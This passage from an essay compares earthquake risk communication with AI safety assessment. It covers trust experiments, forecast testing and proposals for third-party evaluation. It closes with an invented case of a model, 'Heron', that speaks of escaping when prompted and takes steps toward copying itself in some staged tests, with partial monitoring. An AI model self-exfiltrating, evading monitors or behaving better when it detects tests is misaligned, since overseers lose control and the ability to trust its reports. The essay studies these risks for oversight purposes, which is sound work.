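
*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough test. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

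On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 among people who read nothing about uncertainty, 4.31 among those who saw the range, and 3.51 among those who read the sentence. Only the drop among those who read the sentence was larger than chance could easily explain.

Van der Bles and her colleagues then pooled four experiments with 4,249 participants in all. The table gives the effects as standardised differences, meaning the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

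| Compared with people who read nothing about uncertainty | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A difference of 0.15 means about 56% of the people who saw a bare figure trusted it more than the average person who saw a range did. If the range had not affected trust, that share would have been 50%.

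One experiment used statistics on migration, a subject that divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but uncertainty in the figures affected them no differently than it affected other people. This is encouraging for AI assessors, whose readers also start with strong opinions.

The researchers also tried hedging with a single word, such as "estimated" or "around", but readers did not notice any uncertainty. Doubling the width of a range made little difference either, perhaps because readers could not tell what counted as wide.

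In October 2019 the researchers ran a test on the live BBC News website. A story reported an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some readers also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the rate was less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

The comparison between numbers and words was not quite fair, because only the range showed how far off the figure might be. Readers may have disliked the sentence's vagueness rather than its use of words. Either way, a rating such as "low, with substantial uncertainty" looks more like the sentence, which did badly.

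Later work mostly agrees. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and doubts. Readers found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy. Those who began neutral or hostile, the people an official answering a critic mostly needs to reach, found them more trustworthy.

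Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. Batteux and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed people an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that was either confident or open about the unknowns, and then gave them conflicting information about how well the vaccine worked. Trust fell less among those who had read about the unknowns beforehand. A company that says a model "cannot" do something risks a similar loss of trust if someone later gets the model to do it.

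Some evidence conflicts with this. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports two randomised experiments on public health advice during the pandemic. Compared with people who read that the evidence for wearing eye protection was of high quality, those who read that it was of low quality trusted the information less, thought eye protection less effective and were less willing to wear it. This is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it is a problem when officials want people to take a precaution before there is strong evidence for it.

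Evidence from real emergencies is more limited. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group said key information had been missing. But people who already distrusted the vaccines may have been inclined to blame the officials promoting them. *A comparative analysis of experienced uncertainties in relation to risk communication* found that doubts officials left unaddressed were related to trust in the authorities in Nigeria and Guinea, but much less so in Singapore and Germany.

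None of this shows what happens when frightened residents ask officials whether to sleep outdoors. The experiments mostly measured trust minutes after people read one text, with no opponent quoting the uncertain part back at them. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness and competence at about 5.4 out of 7 on average, and an AI company describing its own product might start much lower. The experiments do show that officials cannot assume honesty will reduce public trust. Assessors who can honestly give a range should do so and explain what it means.

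### Publishing the odds in quiet times

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Guido Bertolaso, the official who had planned the reassurance, appointed geoscientists from nine countries to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection to advise Italy on forecasting. Their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), found no reliable way to predict individual large earthquakes in the short term. It recommended that Italy estimate probabilities instead. Operational earthquake forecasting means calculating these probabilities routinely and giving them to people who can use them.

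Seismologists start with the average rate of earthquakes in an area over decades. Each new earthquake raises the short-term probability of another nearby. Larger earthquakes raise it more, and the increase fades with time. Italy's geophysics institute used these patterns to issue daily aftershock forecasts after the L'Aquila earthquake. California was already updating its short-term forecasts every hour, whether or not an earthquake was under way.

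The scientists wanted forecasters to test every model on two qualities before officials relied on it. One is reliability, which means that events happen as often as the model forecasts. Suppose a model has forecast a 1% chance of an earthquake for each of 1,000 separate weeks. If it is reliable, there should have been about ten earthquakes, though chance could make the number anything from about 4 to 16. Thirty would mean the model badly understates the danger.

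Skill means doing better than a simple standard forecast, such as the long-term average. A model that repeated the average every week would be reliable but useless, because its forecast would stay the same during a swarm. Forecasters must also test their models on earthquakes that happen after the forecast, since anyone can adjust a model until it fits the past.

Under the commission's plan, an independent panel of experts would interpret the forecasts and report directly to the head of civil protection. The panel would meet in quiet times as well as emergencies. Officials would decide what to do, preferably using thresholds they had set beforehand by comparing costs and benefits. Thomas Jordan, who chaired the commission, later defended this separation of roles at length.

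The panel would also examine predictions by people like Giampaolo Giuliani. Jordan's commission explained that researchers studying radon and other supposed warning signs tended to publish the cases where a signal came before an earthquake. Few had measured how often the signal appeared with no earthquake, or how often an earthquake came without the signal. Without both rates, nobody can tell how well a signal predicts earthquakes. Assessors can fairly ask a critic who has found something alarming in an AI model's output how often that sign appears without the suspected problem, and how often the problem occurs without the sign.

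Regular forecasts would have made the all-clear at L'Aquila harder to give. Residents could have seen the probability of an earthquake that week, and how it compared with an ordinary week, before anyone argued about radon. An official who announced that there was "no danger" would have contradicted his own agency's figures. Bertolaso would still have wanted to calm people, but journalists could have checked his message against the forecasts.

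#### Objections to the forecasts

Critics object that the probabilities are too small to use, since even a hundredfold rise may leave them around 1%. The commission conceded much of this, and noted that most earlier research on the use of forecasts had assumed high probabilities. Precautions that take little money or effort can still be worthwhile at such odds, but officials have to specify them, because a family in a cracked house can't decide whether to sleep in the car from a probability on a website alone.

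Others doubt that the forecasts do any good. The seismologists Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not vary from day to day or week to week. Someone who straps a bookcase to the wall is safer whatever that week's forecast. Jordan and other defenders of forecasting answered that it can add to permanent preparation. They are right in principle, but most of the benefit is still hypothetical. Probably the best Italian example of a useful precaution is the night people spent outdoors in the Garfagnana in 1920, long before anyone could calculate such a probability.

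The most serious objection is that forecasts distract from weak buildings, a fear shared by most of the seismologists Helene Joffe's team interviewed. The commission itself said the most effective measures available were strict building codes and strengthening old buildings. Nobody can rebuild a city in a week, so a forecast helps with a problem that building codes don't solve. But forecasting and safer buildings compete for money and attention, and a government might prefer the cheaper one. A sensible condition would be that forecasters never get funds meant for strengthening schools and hospitals.

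#### Why AI has no such forecasts

Seismologists can test small probabilities of large earthquakes because small earthquakes are common and earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Thousands of small earthquakes therefore provide some evidence of how often large ones occur. AI assessors have no comparable rule for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from cases of agents misbehaving.

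Waiting for a track record would not help much. Suppose a company announces every quarter that the chance of a catastrophe in the next three months is 1%. If the company is right, it has a 67% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the true chance is 3%, it still has a 30% chance of doing so. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore support the company's figure only slightly, and AI models would have changed greatly in the meantime.

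Assessors could instead forecast events that happen often enough to score the forecasts. Before a release, for example, a developer could publish the probability that someone will defeat the model's safeguards within a month, or a range for the number of serious incidents its staff expect to log that quarter. This would answer part of Ajeya Cotra's complaint that AI companies seldom make claims about risk that others can check. A good score would show that the developer's staff know their own systems, but it would be weaker evidence about events that have never happened.

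### Counterparts proposed for AI

Most proposed reforms to AI assessment concern the evidence behind a rating and what the developer must do when somebody finds a fault in it.

#### Testing the developer's own claims

Under principles Apollo Research published in September 2026, a developer would state its safety claims about its models, for example that training did not reward them for undermining their overseers. Embedded evaluators would then try to verify or refute each claim and report publicly. Apollo took many of the principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and describes them as a minimal starting point. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators specify the claim they designed a test around.

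Working through a list of the developer's claims would help assessors avoid what went wrong in the meeting at L'Aquila, where experts spent their time on an amateur's method and little of it on the danger to the city. With a list, assessors have the same questions to answer whichever critic is in the news. A definite claim is also harder to replace with a vaguer one after it fails.

However, the developer may choose claims it expects to pass. Some claims are also nearly impossible to confirm. Apollo wants developers to be able to say that their models never attempted subversion during internal use, but evaluators can only report that they searched and found no attempts. The principles also cover scheming, so they would not have helped with ChatGPT's flattery.

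In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers also be required to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. Developers usually assume that they have thought of all the important ways their model could do harm, that their test tasks resemble the real ones, and that their testers got the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions and should halt development where the justification is inadequate.

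Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could end humanity, so an opponent might see their proposal as a way to stop AI altogether. But a list of assumptions would be useful even to someone who rejects the halt, because a sceptic who thinks a test exaggerates the danger could use the list to identify which assumption is wrong.

#### Publishing the limits of access

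Under the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its reports are to include the questions it could not assess, so that readers do not mistake a narrow search for a thorough one.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how useful such details are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had six days inside OpenAI. They could not question the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers who know these limits can still learn a lot from the findings, but will give less weight to what the investigators did not find.

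Several groups have tried to standardise this information. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things a reader needs to know about an evaluation: who did it, what it covered, which methods the evaluators used, what resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Its researchers compared 24 evaluation reports and 21 governance frameworks with the list. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out the minimum that evaluators should report, including caveats and uncertainty.

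Readers cannot learn from a statement of limits what lies beyond those limits. Such a statement also applies only to outside work, which is the smaller part of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. Assessors have these rights only because companies granted them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that the whole practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that evaluation on their terms will keep serving a narrow, developer-centred purpose.

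#### A duty to respond

Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded assessors work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including recommendations the developer has not yet dealt with. The developer would make one senior employee formally accountable for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matured, the worst of them would go to a government body.

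This proposal addresses a problem the Belfer Center found: the public can rarely tell whether a company acted on an outside finding. A company would have to say whether it had fixed the weakness, disputed the finding, or decided to do nothing. But it could still promise a repair and do it badly. The proposal covers findings by admitted assessors, so a hobbyist's report could remain unanswered.

Illinois already requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified independent evaluators. An auditor hired by the company has a reason not to upset its client, so the audit's credibility depends heavily on who can see it.

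#### Lessons from food, drugs and transport

Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently under formal arrangements, modelled on those industries, for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The main difference between AI evaluators and these oversight bodies is the source of their authority. American law lets federal inspectors into nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses, and banks cannot choose their examiners.

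American transport offers a useful model of a duty to respond to safety recommendations without a duty to adopt them. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether it will adopt all, part or none of it, and give reasons for refusing. If AI companies had been under a similar duty, Casper's team would have known how many of the 154 findings without a documented response the companies had fixed, how many they had rejected, and why.

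The hardest problem in inspecting AI is that no one has an accepted limit for how often a model may try to deceive its developer, or a settled way to measure it. A food inspector, by contrast, can measure bacteria against an established limit, and a drug regulator can demand a trial. Even an AI inspector with full legal powers would still have to argue about what the results meant. Official status doesn't guarantee success either. American bank examiners had extensive access to the large banks before 2008 but didn't prevent the financial crisis.

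### A reply to an invented warning

Suppose a retired engineer publishes 60 conversations with an AI model called Heron. In them, Heron says that it only pretends to obey and will copy itself out of its developer's computers before the end of March. Millions of people read the conversations, and the developer's staff spend a week checking them.

The assessors find that the engineer had asked Heron to speak as a "hidden self" that resents its makers. When they repeat her 60 prompts, Heron talks about escaping in 54 of its replies. When they ask instead for a hidden self that is secretly contented, Heron describes contentment in 57 out of 60. In 600 conversations that do not mention a hidden self, it never talks about escaping. Heron would probably write such things on request whether or not it had a plan to escape, so the engineer's conversations should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether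 it has one.

The staff also have a worrying result of their own. They gave Heron 400 staged opportunities to copy itself, and it took at least one step towards doing so in nine of them. The previous model took such a step in one of 400. If the two models were equally likely to do this, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

The developer could publish this reply:

> The conversations are genuine, and we got similar answers ourselves. Heron gave them because the prompts asked for a rebellious hidden self, and when we asked for a contented one, it described that instead. The conversations give no reason to expect an escape in March. Our own tests do give some reason for concern. In 400 staged opportunities to copy itself, Heron took a step towards doing so nine times, while the previous model did so once. We searched three months of network records and found no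 sign that Heron had copied itself. Our monitors covered 94% of its work inside the company. We do not know what it did in the other 6%, or whether it behaved better in our tests because it recognised them. Our staff put the chance that Heron copies itself out of our computers in the next three months at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and it is higher than our estimate for the previous model. We have cut off Heron's internet access until monitoring covers all its work, which should lower the risk, but we have not yet tested by how much. We would raise our estimate if Heron tried to copy itself during ordinary work, or if someone got these answers without asking for a hidden self. We would lower it after clean results in tests that Heron could not tell from real work. We will publish an update on 1 April, whatever has happened by then.

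Every sentence in the reply's first paragraph is true, but on its own the paragraph would lead readers to believe there is no problem, which the staff's evidence contradicts. A press office would still be tempted to publish only that paragraph. The reply does not mention that the engineer has no training in AI, because her prompts would have produced the same answers if a professor had entered them.

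The person who ran the staged tests should approve the final wording. At L'Aquila, nobody was responsible for checking that the public statement matched the scientists' analysis, a check that takes an hour. An outside assessor could confirm the network search and the 94%, which readers otherwise have to take on trust. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", so even with that confirmation, the nine attempts would be weak evidence if the staged opportunities were unrealistic.

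Some newspapers would report this reply as the company admitting a 1 in 50 chance of its AI escaping, and would leave out the lower figure. Lawyers would prefer to publish no number. The experiments on trust don't show how bad the reaction would be, because none of the participants were reading about a machine that might escape. The range is also wide, and a critic could fairly ask how the staff chose its upper and lower figures. The staff should be ready to explain, and to admit it if two colleagues gave very different answers.

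If nothing has happened by 1 April, the developer should not announce that this proves the engineer wrong. It had itself estimated at least a 98% chance that nothing would happen in March. The faults in her prompts are the evidence against her claim, and they were already clear before March ended.
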